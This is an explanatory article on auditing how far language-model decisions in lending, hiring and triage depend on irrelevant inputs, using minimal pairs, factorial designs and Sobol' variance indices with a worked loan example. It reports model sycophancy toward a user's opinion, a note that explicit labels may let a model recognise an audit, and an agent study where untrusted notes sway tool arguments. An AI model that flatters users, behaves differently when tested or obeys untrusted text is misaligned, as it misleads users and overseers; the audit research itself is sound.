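# Measuring how much a language model's decisions depend on inputs that should be irrelevant

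## What such an audit measures

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to a written prompt. People are now testing these programs for decisions such as scoring job applications, recommending credit and drafting assessments of emergency patients, according to *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026). In an audit of input dependence, an auditor changes parts of the prompt, records how the decision changes, and works out how much of that change each part accounts for.

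Suppose a loan officer pastes an application into a prompt and asks a model to score it from 0 to 100. The prompt contains the applicant's income, credit history and requested loan. It also contains the applicant's name and perhaps a remark from the officer ("I like this one"), and it presents the facts in some layout, such as a table or a paragraph. The score should depend on income and credit history, but not on the name, the remark or the layout. Researchers have mostly studied the improper influence of each of these separately.

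The officer's remark tests for sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits Sharma and colleagues with the popular definition of sycophancy as a tendency to give answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. This definition suits questions with a known answer better than a loan decision, where nobody yet knows whether the applicant will repay. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) does not require factual error. It defines sycophancy as affirming what the user believes at the expense of independent judgement, so agreement alone does not qualify. This matters for the loan because an officer who has met the applicant may know something that is not in the file. An audit can measure how far the score shifts towards the officer's opinion, but whether the shift is a fault depends on whether the auditor wrote a remark with some evidence in it, such as "I have checked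 her accounts", or one with almost none, such as "I like this one".

When a model's decision depends on a name, the failure is bias. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) define bias as a difference between groups in a setting where group membership should not affect the outcome. They chose test questions that meet this condition. Their salary questions, for example, state the job, the company, the location, and the user's education and experience, so there is no legitimate reason for the recommended salary to vary with the user's race or gender.

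Researchers use the term "prompt sensitivity" for a model's dependence on the layout or wording of its prompt. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) gives as examples changes to the wording or template and small spelling errors, which can alter the output without altering what the prompt means. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, measured prompt sensitivity in 50 open-source models and found that larger models were less sensitive.

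All of this belongs in one audit because the procedure is the same in each case (change an input and look at the score) and because the failures can combine. A model can treat two groups alike under one layout and differently under another, which an auditor who studies names and layouts separately cannot detect.

### The basic terms

A *factor* is one feature of the prompt that the auditor varies, and its *levels* are the values it can take. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) is a test built from requests for charitable aid in which the claimant's race has four levels, gender has two, the kind of need has three and the stated cause of the need has five. With five scenarios for each kind of need, that makes 600 different requests. The audit gives no information about features the auditor holds fixed. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are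 false*, stress that analysts of mathematical models in general explore only the assumptions they choose to vary.

The *input distribution* is the auditor's choice of how often each combination of levels occurs. The simplest choice is to weight every combination equally. A lender that receives 90% of its applications as tables might prefer to give tables 90% of the weight.

The *score* is the number the auditor takes from the model's answer: a rating, a probability, or a yes/no decision coded 1 or 0. One answer can supply more than one score. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) had a model decide mortgage applications by replying only "A" for approve or "B" for deny. They recorded both the decision and a margin, the difference between the raw numbers the model computes for the two replies before choosing one. The margin shows shifts too small to change the decision.

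A *model call* is one run of the model on one prompt. Auditors count model calls to measure how much time and money an audit takes, since the calls account for most of both.

A *minimal pair* is two prompts that differ in only one factor. Tripathy and Buckmann made 1,500 pairs in which the credit score, income, location and loan were the same, but one prompt had a name associated with Black Americans and the other had a name associated with White Americans. They found no difference between the groups in approval rates or in margins. Only the name could explain a systematic difference within these pairs, but its effect can depend on whatever the auditor left fixed, here the instructions around the application. When Tripathy and Buckmann let a second language model rewrite the prompt step by step, it found versions that produced a substantial bias against applicants with Black-associated names,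 even when that model was not explicitly asked for a biased outcome.

### One prompt or the whole range

In *local* measurement, the auditor takes one prompt as a baseline, changes one thing, and records how the score changes. A gradient is also local, because it gives the effect of a vanishingly small change at one input. In *global* measurement, the auditor varies all the factors together over the whole input distribution, with no privileged baseline, and attributes the resulting variation in the score to those factors. *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (Sobol', 2001) makes much the same distinction, treating local sensitivity as a property of one particular solution and global sensitivity as a property of the model.

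The common shortcut is to start from a baseline and change one factor at a time, resetting each before changing the next. The auditor can then attribute any difference to the factor that changed, but never sees what happens when two factors change together. With two levels per factor, this method tests only 5 of the 16 possible prompts for four factors, and 11 of 1,024 for ten.

How much this matters depends on whether the effects add up. If they do, switching the name has the same effect under every layout, so the choice of baseline doesn't matter and the shortcut loses nothing. Otherwise there is an *interaction*, meaning that the joint effect of two changes differs from the sum of their separate effects, and the result of a one-at-a-time test depends on the baseline. The auditor usually doesn't know in advance which case applies, and one-at-a-time data can't be used to find out. The error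 is common outside AI too. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 subject areas and judged that 42% had failed to explore the space of their inputs properly.

Local results are still true of the prompt where the auditor measured them. A lender that will only ever use one fixed template may reasonably care only about that template, though the applications will still vary. But it is a mistake to report a local result as a property of the model.

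### A worked example

A small invented model makes the difference concrete. It has four factors, each with two levels coded +1 and −1:

- $Q$, the quality of the application: strong (+1) or weak (−1)
- $O$, the user's stated opinion of the applicant: favourable (+1) or unfavourable (−1)
- $I$, the applicant's identity: group A (+1) or group B (−1)
- $F$, the format: table (+1) or paragraph (−1)

Each factor takes its two levels equally often and independently of the others, so all 16 combinations are equally likely. The score is

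$$Y = 50 + 20Q + 6O + 8 \cdot I \cdot F$$

Going from −1 to +1 is a step of two units, so a strong application scores 40 points more than a weak one and a favourable opinion adds 12 points, whatever the other factors are. The 40 points are what the lender wants. The 12 points are sycophancy, provided the opinion carries no evidence. Identity and format appear only in the last term, as a product. These are all 16 scores:

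| Application and opinion | Table, group A | Table, group B | Paragraph, group A | Paragraph, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, favourable | 84 | 68 | 68 | 84 |
| Strong, unfavourable | 72 | 56 | 56 | 72 |
| Weak, favourable | 44 | 28 | 28 | 44 |
| Weak, unfavourable | 32 | 16 | 16 | 32 |

An auditor who tests for bias with minimal pairs might happen to format every application as a table and find that the applicant from group A scores 16 points higher in every pair. A colleague who writes the applications as paragraphs might find that group A scores 16 points lower in every pair. Both built their pairs correctly, but each would be wrong to generalize from one format, and running thousands more pairs in that format would only make them more confident in the wrong conclusion. Switching $I$ from −1 to +1 changes the score by $16F$, which is +16 in one format and −16 in the other.

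The effect of identity is exactly zero when averaged over both formats. An auditor who varied the format but reported only this average would also make a mistake, by concluding that identity does not matter when it affects every applicant's score. Suppose the lender approves scores of 60 and above. In a given format, a strong applicant whom the officer dislikes either gets the loan with a score of 72 or loses it with 56, depending only on the applicant's group. The effect of format also averages to zero, because a table raises group A's scores by 16 points and lowers group B's by 16. Yet the interaction between identity and format accounts for about an eighth of the score's variance, more than the user's opinion does.

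The top row of the table shows the interaction. Group B scores 68 in the table format. Changing either the identity or the format alone raises the score by 16, to 84. If the two effects added, changing both would give 100, but the actual score is 68.

The zero average depends on the even split between formats. If three in four applications came as tables, the average effect of identity would be $16 \times (0.75 - 0.25) = 8$ points in favour of group A, with no change in the model. An average effect therefore means little unless the auditor also states the input distribution.

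Real models can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, and effects rarely cancel as neatly as they do in the invented example. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of political bias in language models, varied seven factors, including the language and the wording of the instructions, and separated the variation due to these factors from the variation due to the model's own probabilities over possible answers. The invented example has no variation of the second kind, so 16 model calls capture all of the variation.

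A reversal of sign, on the other hand, has been found in practice. Lukk tested 14 models and found that they gave ethnic minority claimants higher ratings when they rated requests one by one, but placed some minority groups lower when they ranked requests side by side. Format here means the kind of question, which is a larger change than turning a table into a paragraph. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, using five models and 40,726 requests, and did not find it. Their primary test was the interaction between group and question format in hiring, which is equivalent to the $I \cdot F$ term above. The estimate was close to zero, but its interval was wide enough to contain a reversal as large as Lukk's. The reversal therefore looks less general than it did from Lukk's charity results, but this test does not rule it out. Both studies could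 test for a reversal only because they varied the group and the question format in the same audit.

### Where the methods come from

Global sensitivity analysis grew out of the statistical design of experiments and the study of computer simulations. In *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models*, Sobol' (1990) proved that a function can be split into parts that each depend on a single input or a combination of inputs, and proposed estimating their influence by random sampling. Max Morris's *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments* (1991) made one-at-a-time testing global by repeating the changes from many randomly chosen baselines. *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* (Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues, 2024) describes how the methods spread through engineering, environmental modelling and nuclear waste management.

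Auditors of language models can use these tools almost unchanged, because the estimates require only the system's inputs and outputs. According to Sobol', the main breakthrough of his earlier work was a way to compute the indices from the function's values alone. A lender that accesses a commercial model over the internet can send prompts and read answers but cannot inspect the model's parameters or derivatives. It can still run a global audit once it has decided which factors to vary, how often each combination should occur, and what number to take from the answer.

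## Choosing the inputs to vary and the output to score

An audit measures how far each factor moves the score, but statistics can't determine whether the factor should move it. A patient's age can properly change the dose a doctor prescribes, but an applicant's age usually shouldn't change the score on a loan application. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, describe a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something "an analyst thinks shouldn't matter", and they leave that judgement to each analyst and each use.

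Test designers often assume that a model should always treat groups alike. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 made this assumption. Some of their counterexamples come from US law. For example, a shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a job applicant's hijab, but not for a baseball cap. They separate descriptive tests, whose answers depend on facts such as the law, from normative tests, whose answers depend on a value that someone could dispute. A loan audit is normative, so the auditor should write down the value it depends on.

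Averaging over many kinds of decision can hide the fact that an input is relevant to some of them. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) varied age, gender and race in 70 yes/no decisions and found that Claude 2 was less favourable to people over 60. The decisions included credit cards and mortgages, but also enlistment and organ transplants, where age may well be relevant, so the overall average is not a clean measure of bias. Tamkin and colleagues also reported effects for each decision, which are easier to interpret.

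### Two formal definitions

Veitch and colleagues turn the judgement into an equation. Let $Z$ be the feature that should not matter, and let $X(z)$ be the input as it would have been if $Z$ had taken the value $z$, with all else left fixed. A model $f$ is *counterfactually invariant* to $Z$ if, for essentially every input,

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

Nobody can tell from ordinary data whether an irrelevant input changed a language model's decision, because each text exists in only one version. An auditor can write a second version that differs only in that input, and the two versions form a minimal pair.

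Exact equality is a demanding standard. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) instead requires $|f(x) - f(x')| \le \epsilon$ for every text $x$ and every altered version $x'$, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. It also leaves out pairs whose answers should differ. For example, a filter for abusive comments should arguably score "That's so gay" higher than "That's so straight", since only "gay" is commonly used as an insult.

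*Counterfactual fairness* concerns the person more than the text. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair to an individual if it would have had the same distribution had that individual belonged to another group. Take a person in group $a$ with other observed facts $x$, and let $\hat{Y}_{g}$ be the prediction this person would receive as a member of group $g$, with all the consequences of that membership. The prediction is counterfactually fair if

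$$\Pr(\hat{Y}_{g} = y \mid x, a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a)$$

for every outcome $y$ and every group $g$. The probabilities allow for what nobody has observed about the person's background. The definition takes the list of protected attributes as given, so it too leaves the judgement to someone else.

Veitch and colleagues treat the two definitions as equivalent when $Z$ is a protected attribute such as race. The alternative file $X(z)$ that an auditor needs depends on what $Z$ stands for. If $Z$ is the name printed on the application, $X(z)$ is the same file with a different name, but if $Z$ is the applicant's race, $X(z)$ is the file this person would have had after a life in the other group, perhaps with another job and another income. Swapping names tests only whether the decision depends on the name. In one of Kusner and colleagues' examples, a prejudiced employer turns an applicant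 away, and the lack of a job makes default more likely. A model that uses employment in its score can ignore the name and still produce scores that reflect the employer's prejudice.

The two tests can give opposite results. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that cannot observe aggressive driving but knows that aggressive drivers prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that prices on colour alone overcharges members of that race without using race. In the linear version of the example, an insurer that uses both colour and race charges fairly, because knowing the driver's race lets it subtract the part of the colour preference that is unrelated to driving. Yet when both insurers are tested on a minimal pair, with the same red car and a driver of a different race, only the fair insurer's price changes.

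Researchers also disagree about how much counterfactual fairness adds to *demographic parity*, the simpler requirement that decisions have the same distribution in each group. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies parity, and that a trivial modification makes any algorithm with parity counterfactually fair. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the equivalence. An auditor has to measure the model in use, without modifications, and that model can satisfy parity without being counterfactually fair. In the invented loan model, groups A and B have the same eight scores, so parity holds exactly, but switching the group moves every application's score by 16 points.

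### Which evidence may settle which decision

When a model acts as an agent, it chooses a software tool to run and fills in the tool's arguments, so an input's relevance has to be judged separately for the choice of tool and for each argument. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to email a contract to Alice. Its prompt contains a trusted directory entry, an out-of-date address from memory, and an untrusted note naming other recipients. The old address is irrelevant to whether the agent should send an email, but it competes with the directory entry as the address to use.

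Liao and colleagues therefore labelled each factor for each tool choice and each argument. A factor is valid if its source has the authority to settle that choice and it supports the right answer. It is invalid if its source lacks that authority and it supports a competing answer. All other factors are neutral, including a correct note from an unauthorized source. Each of the 450 tasks has eight factors and three choices (one tool and two arguments), which makes 1,350 choices and 10,800 labels.

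Three outside annotators relabelled 300 of the choices. Their agreement was 0.671, or 0.608 on Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. On the simpler question of whether a factor was invalid, agreement rose to 0.854 (kappa 0.626). Their consensus matched the original labels 78.9% of the time. The annotators were PhD-level and had a written guide, so others would probably dispute a fair number of the labels from an auditor working alone without a guide.

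The main test adds one statement to a complete prompt and changes only the label on its source, from trusted and current to untrusted and external. Across five models, the action differed in 5.4% of prompt pairs when the statement competed with the right answer and in 1.7% when it supported that answer. Some dependence on the label is desirable, because a model should give less weight to a competing statement from an untrusted source. Labeling the competing statement untrusted changed 4.0% of actions from wrong to right and 1.2% from right to wrong. The problem is that the models still gave the untrusted statement some weight. In the four models for which Liao and colleagues measured this, it lowered the log-odds of the right answer (a rescaled probability) by 1.1, compared with 2.1 for a trusted statement. The pooled rate also hides large differences between models. When the statement competed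 with the right answer, the label changed 0.8% of Qwen3-4B's actions and 15.0% of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's.

Another test is to remove evidence. Liao and colleagues deleted one valid factor from the prompt, then deleted all the invalid ones as well. In 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons (95% interval 2.1 to 3.0), the model was right with the full prompt, wrong without the valid factor, and right again once the invalid factors were also gone. In one baggage task, the user authorizes two bags but an old preference says four. Qwen3-4B answered two with the full prompt, four without the authorization, and two again when the old preference was also removed. An ordinary accuracy test would miss this because the model's answer to the full prompt is correct.

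Liao and colleagues built the prompts to contain conflicts, so the 2.4% does not estimate the error rate of agents in use. The deletions implicate the invalid factors as a group but don't show which one was responsible. And because the source label is just text in the prompt, the test cannot show whether a model keeps track of where information actually came from.

### Writing the versions

Many mistakes in designing factors come from changing more than the auditor intended. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) proposes that all versions contain the same request, word for word, and differ only in the signal about the user. When the signal is dialect, the wording itself has to change, so the versions have to match in meaning instead. Some signals also carry relevant information. A user who mentions being "VP of Strategy at a consulting firm" signals status but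 also hints at what kind of answer would be useful. The officer's remark in the loan prompt has the same problem if it contains evidence.

Tonneau and colleagues found that the choice of signal for race can change the conclusion. They signalled race by name, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label, in three tasks and three models. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least two signals produced gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The signals also changed how hard the prompt was to read, and reading difficulty predicted the answers in all nine combinations. OLMo-2 never predicted that a user writing in African American English was Black, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models. An auditor using only dialect might have reported an effect of race that was at least partly an effect of wording.

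Explicit signals of a trait are clearer than implicit ones but may be less realistic. Tamkin and colleagues found larger effects for race when they stated it than when they implied it with a name, and *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) likewise reports stronger bias with highly explicit signals. An explicit label may also trigger safeguards that hide the model's usual behaviour, or let the model recognise the audit. A null result with names, though, may just mean that the model didn't infer the user's race. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified Black users 99.3% of the time from explicit labels but only 8.6% to 35.6% of the time from names, depending on the list of names. It is safer to use several kinds of signal, report each one separately, and ask the model what it infers from them.

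The auditor should also choose each factor's level independently of the others, because the factors are correlated in real applications. If three quarters of group A's applications were strong and only one quarter of group B's were, then in the invented model, with formats evenly split, group A would average 60 points and group B 40. The average effect of identity is zero in that model, so the whole gap would come from quality. Testing every combination of levels removes the gap. Tamkin and colleagues tested every combination of nine ages, three genders, five races and 70 templates, for 9,450 prompts.

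Some combinations of inputs, however, make no sense. Tamkin and colleagues threw out templates that mentioned children or students, to avoid phrases such as "a 90-year-old child". But their ages ran up to 100, and one template they kept describes a junior accountant with a few years of experience. If a model is less favorable to a 100-year-old version of this applicant, it may be reacting to the odd combination rather than to age itself. Deleting only the odd combinations would make the factors dependent again, so it is better to pick levels that make sense in every combination. *Discrimination by LLMs* (Huijzer and Chen, 2025) reused the templates with ages 25, 45 and 65, though this left the effect of very old ages untested.

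Deleting a factor's text to test whether it matters also shortens the prompt, and a missing fact can itself be informative. A prompt without a signal is not neutral either. In Tonneau and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 and OLMo-2 guessed that nearly all unmarked users were White. Liao and colleagues compared deleting the text with replacing it with a placeholder on 90 choices. The average share of interaction strength involving invalid factors was nearly the same (35.8% with deletion, 35.3% with placeholders), but for individual choices the two methods differed by 7.4 percentage points on average. Either method is probably adequate for an overall figure, but an auditor should not rely on just one of them to explain a single decision.

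Relevant factors also need a sensible range. In the invented model, if the gap between strong and weak applications were 20 points instead of 40, the interaction between identity and format would account for about a third of the score's variance instead of an eighth, even though the model would treat identity the same way. The range also determines whether a decision can change at all, since changing the name on a very weak application won't get it accepted. An auditor can concentrate on close cases, where a factor is most likely to change the decision, but the results won't represent the average over all applicants.

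### Choosing the scale of the score

For a yes/no decision the auditor can often read off $p$, the model's probability of answering yes. Tamkin and colleagues converted it to *log-odds*, $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, which is zero at $p = 0.5$ and has no upper or lower limit. The same step in log-odds means very different things in probability:

| Probability of yes | After adding 2 to the log-odds | Change in probability | Decision with a cut-off at 0.5 |
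|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.45 | +0.35 | stays no |
| 0.30 | 0.76 | +0.46 | no becomes yes |
| 0.50 | 0.88 | +0.38 | tie becomes yes |
| 0.990 | 0.9986 | +0.0086 | stays yes |

The change in the last row is nearly negligible for one applicant, but over 10,000 applicants it would reduce refusals from 100 to about 14 if the lender sampled its decisions from these probabilities. Such shifts near certainty are easier to see in log-odds, though the number of people affected is calculated from the probabilities.

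Whether an effect is scored in log-odds or in probability can change which model looks more biased. Huijzer and Chen estimated the effect of describing an applicant as African-American instead of European-American, using English prompts that stated the applicant's background. The effect in log-odds was 0.327 for GPT-4o and 0.157 for GPT-3.5, which makes GPT-4o look twice as biased. But for their reference applicant, a 65-year-old man, GPT-3.5 has the slightly larger effect in probability, because GPT-4o started from a much higher chance of yes. The coefficients imply a rise from 0.88 to 0.91 for GPT-4o and from 0.52 to 0.56 for GPT-3.5.

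Whether two changes interact also depends on the scale. Suppose each change adds 2 to the log-odds whatever else is in the prompt, so they do not interact on that scale. From a starting probability of 0.50, either change alone raises the probability to 0.88, and both together raise it to 0.98. Adding the two separate gains to 0.50 would give 1.26, which is impossible for a probability, so an auditor who scores probabilities will find an interaction. Scoring the yes/no decision as 1 or 0 distorts more, because the score stays the same until the probability crosses the cut-off and then changes by a full 1. But the decision is what the applicant experiences, and an auditor without access to the model's probabilities may have no other output to score.

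Dividing by the combined probability of "yes" and "no" can hide the fact that a model puts most of its probability on other responses. Tamkin and colleagues checked for this and found that the two answers together took more than 99% of the probability on average. Even closely related scales can produce different rankings of which choices are most affected. When Liao and colleagues replaced log-odds with the logarithm of the probability, the new ranking of choices by the influence of invalid factors correlated at only 0.633 with the original.

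For an open-ended answer, such as a written credit assessment, the auditor can have a second model, the judge, rate it. Abeliuk and colleagues suggest rating against a checklist of required information. But a judge that reads the applicant's name may be influenced by it, so the rating mixes the judge's own dependence on the name with the audited model's. Huijzer and Chen partly addressed this problem in their test of summaries by using a script to mask the demographic words before scoring the text.

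A lender that automates approvals should use the decision as its main score and report the probability or log-odds alongside it, since these can reveal shifts that have not yet changed an outcome. Auditors should choose the scale before seeing results, because with four to pick from it is easy to find one that gives the answer they prefer.

### Negative controls

A *negative control* is a factor that the auditor expects to have no effect. The auditor tests it in the same way as the other factors, and a clear effect suggests a fault in the procedure or an unexpected dependence.

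In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked models to choose between two drugs described by efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, each rated low, medium or high. They fitted a logistic regression to the choices and used it to identify the attribute that best explained each new choice. In two control versions, they replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, either packaging symmetry or the thickness of the label's border. The models named the irrelevant attribute as most important in 0.2% to 0.3% of answers, and it was the best explanation according to the regression in 1.1% to 1.6% of cases. Choosing among the four attributes at random would select it 25% of the time.

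This is good evidence that the regression was not finding patterns in noise, but weaker evidence that the models ignored the packaging, because the test counts only the most important attribute in each choice. A small, steady preference for symmetrical packaging would almost never make packaging the most important attribute. An auditor who wants to rule out small effects should check the estimated size of the control's effect and the uncertainty of that estimate.

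A control can also be too weak to rule out other explanations. Liao and colleagues tested whether invalid factors accounted for a disproportionate share of interaction strength. Their share was 6.1 percentage points higher than with randomly shuffled labels. But it was 1.8 points lower when the comparison was with other factors that played the same role in the prompt, where possible by offering a rival value for the same argument. The excess in the first comparison may therefore have come from offering a rival answer, whether or not the source had authority.

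For the loan audit, an easy control would be to vary a random reference number on the application. A more demanding control is to replace a name with another name from the same group. If that moves the score as much as changing the group does, the auditor has found that the score depends on names but has no evidence yet that it depends on group.

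## Splitting the score's variance among the inputs

After choosing the factors, the input distribution and the score, the auditor can calculate how much of the score's variation each factor accounts for. The usual measure of variation is the *variance*, the average squared distance between the score and its mean. In the invented loan model, the mean is 50 and the variance is 500. Sobol's method splits this variance into parts due to single factors and parts due to combinations of factors.

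### Main effects and interactions

*Sobol' Indices* (Owen, 2016) traces the idea of splitting variance among inputs to a 1923 study of potatoes by Fisher and MacKenzie, and illustrates it with invented yields for four varieties under three fertilizers. The mean yield is 123.0 kg. Potatoes grown with the third fertilizer average 19.4 kg more than that, and the first variety averages 1.1 kg less. If these effects simply added, the first variety with the third fertilizer would yield 141.3 kg. Its yield in the example is 151.8 kg, so this combination has an interaction of 10.5 kg.

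The same arithmetic works for any number of factors. Let $E[Y \mid X_i]$ be the average score when factor $i$ is held at one level and all the others vary. Then define

$$f_0 = E[Y], \qquad f_i = E[Y \mid X_i] - f_0, \qquad f_{ij} = E[Y \mid X_i, X_j] - f_i - f_j - f_0,$$

and continue in the same way for sets of three or more, each time subtracting the terms for all the smaller sets. Here $f_i$ is the *main effect* of factor $i$, and $f_{ij}$ is the interaction between $i$ and $j$. Adding all the terms back together gives the score exactly, because the last term is whatever the others leave over.

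Four factors give 16 terms, but in the loan model 12 of them are zero. Strong applications average 70, so the main effect of quality is +20 for strong and −20 for weak. Applications with favourable opinions average 56, so the main effect of opinion is ±6. Each group and each format averages 50, so neither factor has a main effect. But group A's applications in table format average 58, and the 8 points above the mean come entirely from the interaction between group and format.

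The variance splits in the same way if the factors are independent. Each term then averages to zero over any one of its own factors. Averaging $f_{ij}$ over $X_j$, for example, leaves $E[Y \mid X_i] - f_i - f_0$, which is zero by the definition of $f_i$. Now multiply two different terms together. At least one of them contains a factor that the other lacks, and averaging over that factor first makes the product zero. When the auditor squares the whole sum to get the variance, all the cross products therefore vanish and only the squares remain:

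$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \sum_i V_i + \sum_{i<j} V_{ij} + \dots + V_{1 \dots d},$$

where each $V$ is the variance of the matching term. For the loan model this is $400 + 36 + 64 = 500$.

### First-order, total and group indices

The *first-order index* is the share of the variance that a factor explains alone:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid X_i])}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

The *total index* also counts every interaction that involves the factor. Writing $X_{-i}$ for all the factors except $i$, it is

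$$T_i = \frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_{-i})]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

To compute $T_i$, the auditor finds the variance when only factor $i$ changes, then averages it over all settings of the other factors. For identity, the two groups' scores always lie 16 points apart, 8 on either side of their mean, so the variance is 64 in every setting. The total index is $64/500 = 0.128$. The first-order index is zero because both groups average 50.

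| Factor | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Opinion | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| Identity | 0 | 0.128 |
| Format | 0 | 0.128 |
| Sum | 0.872 | 1.128 |

The first-order indices sum to 1 minus the share of variance due to interactions. The total indices sum to more than 1 because the indices for identity and format each include the whole interaction between them. Owen shows that the sum of the total indices equals the average number of factors per term, weighted by variance, so a sum of 1 means that no factors interact.

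A study that reports only first-order indices can leave much of the variance unexplained. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, asked language models whether a university should admit an applicant, and computed first-order indices for four facts in the application. For Llama-3.1-8B, with no names in the prompts, the indices were 0.41 for grade point average, 0.07 for recommendation letters, 0.02 for club activities and 0.01 for the university. They add up to 0.51, so if the estimates are accurate and the facts varied independently, almost half of the variance came from interactions (perhaps good letters help only applicants with good grades). Total indices would have shown which facts were involved in those interactions.

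An auditor can also compute both indices for a set of factors $u$, by replacing $X_i$ with $X_u$ and $X_{-i}$ with all the factors outside the set. The first-order index then includes interactions within the set, and the total index adds interactions between the set and everything else. For opinion and identity together, the values are 0.072 and 0.200. The two indices are related by $T_u = 1 - S_{-u}$. Quality is the lender's only relevant factor and explains 80% of the variance alone, so the total index of everything that should not matter is 0.20.

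Group indices matter for people who belong to two disadvantaged groups at once. *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues, 2021) considers an output equal to the product of two protected attributes. If these are race and gender, each coded ±1, each attribute has a first-order index of zero, but the pair has an index of 1. An audit that used only first-order indices would therefore find no dependence on race or gender in a model that depended on nothing else. The paper also connects the indices to existing definitions of fairness. For a yes/no decision, a first-order index of zero for a protected attribute is the same as demographic parity under the audit's input distribution. The paper matches the total index to the stricter requirement of avoiding disparate treatment, under which changing only the attribute may not change the decision.

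A total index of zero means that changing the factor never changes the score anywhere in the tested distribution. Variances can't be negative, so if their average over all the settings is zero, the variance must be zero in every setting that the auditor gave any weight. This does not cover levels outside the audit, such as a third group or a name that nobody tried. A first-order index of zero means only that the average score is the same at every level of the factor, as it is for identity. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (Hart and Gremaud, 2018) describes the total index as an approximation error. The best prediction of the loan score that ignores identity is $50 + 20Q + 6O$. It is always wrong by 8 points, and dividing the squared error by the score's variance gives identity's total index, $8^2/500 = 0.128$.

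It also requires a score without randomness. If the model gives different answers to the same prompt, $\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_{-i})$ includes that noise. Suppose random variation adds 100 squared points to the loan score's variance. A meaningless reference number would then appear to have a total index of $100/600$, or 0.17. Running prompts more than once makes it possible to separate out the noise. *Brittlebench* (2026) splits the variance of a model's correctness into the difficulty of the question, the effect of changing the prompt, and run-to-run variation. Its main results use only two components, so it treats the reported effect of the prompt as an upper bound.

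### Shares depend on everything else that varies

If the lender's supplier updates the model to give quality half the weight, identity's total index rises from 0.128 to 0.32, just as it would with a narrower range of applications. An update that doubled the weight on quality would make the bias appear to shrink by more than two thirds:

| Coefficient of quality | Variance of the score | Identity's total index | Identity's unnormalised effect | Gap between groups in each pair |
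|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 0.320 | 64 | 16 points |
| 20 | 500 | 0.128 | 64 | 16 points |
| 40 | 1,700 | 0.038 | 64 | 16 points |

Under a rule such as "identity's index must stay below 0.05", the last model would pass and the first would fail, although an applicant loses the same 16 points in both. The auditor should therefore also report the numerator, here 64 squared points, or its square root, 8 points. The 8 points are each group's distance from the midpoint between them, so the gap an applicant would notice is twice that, 16 points. Owen likewise notes that normalised indices have no units, so anyone who needs an answer in metres or euros has to go back to the numerator.

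The unnormalised effects also help explain why a share has changed. Cyberey and colleagues had models rate the credit risk of 1,000 loan applicants, then inserted first names into the profiles. For Qwen2.5-7B, the first-order index rose from 0.15 to 0.22 for the applicant's checking account, fell from 0.38 to 0.32 for employment duration, and stayed at 0.24 for credit history. A change in the total variance alone would have scaled all three by the same proportion. Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the names may have altered how the model used the other facts. Estimation error could also be responsible, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the shares alone.

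### Adding the direction

A variance has no sign. The index of 0.072 for the officer's opinion would be the same if the model disliked every applicant whom the officer liked. The *average signed effect* supplies the direction. For a move from level $b$ to level $a$ it is

$$A_i(a, b) = E\big[f(a, X_{-i}) - f(b, X_{-i})\big],$$

where $f(a, X_{-i})$ is the score with factor $i$ set to $a$ and the others drawn from the input distribution. It is +40 points for quality and +12 for opinion.

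The average signed effect of identity is zero because the +16 points in tables cancel the −16 in paragraphs. Any two-level factor with a first-order index of zero also has an average signed effect of zero. With an even split, a factor's first-order variance is the square of half its average signed effect, which gives $20^2 = 400$ for quality and $6^2 = 36$ for opinion. The average signed effect shows direction, which the first-order index does not, but both miss effects that cancel.

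Most bias audits report this average. Cyberey and colleagues used it in their input-output tests and found that Llama-3.1-8B predicted bad credit 0.69 percentage points less often for women than for men. A gap that small could mean that the model barely uses gender, or that it favours women in some profiles and men in others, and the total index would show which.

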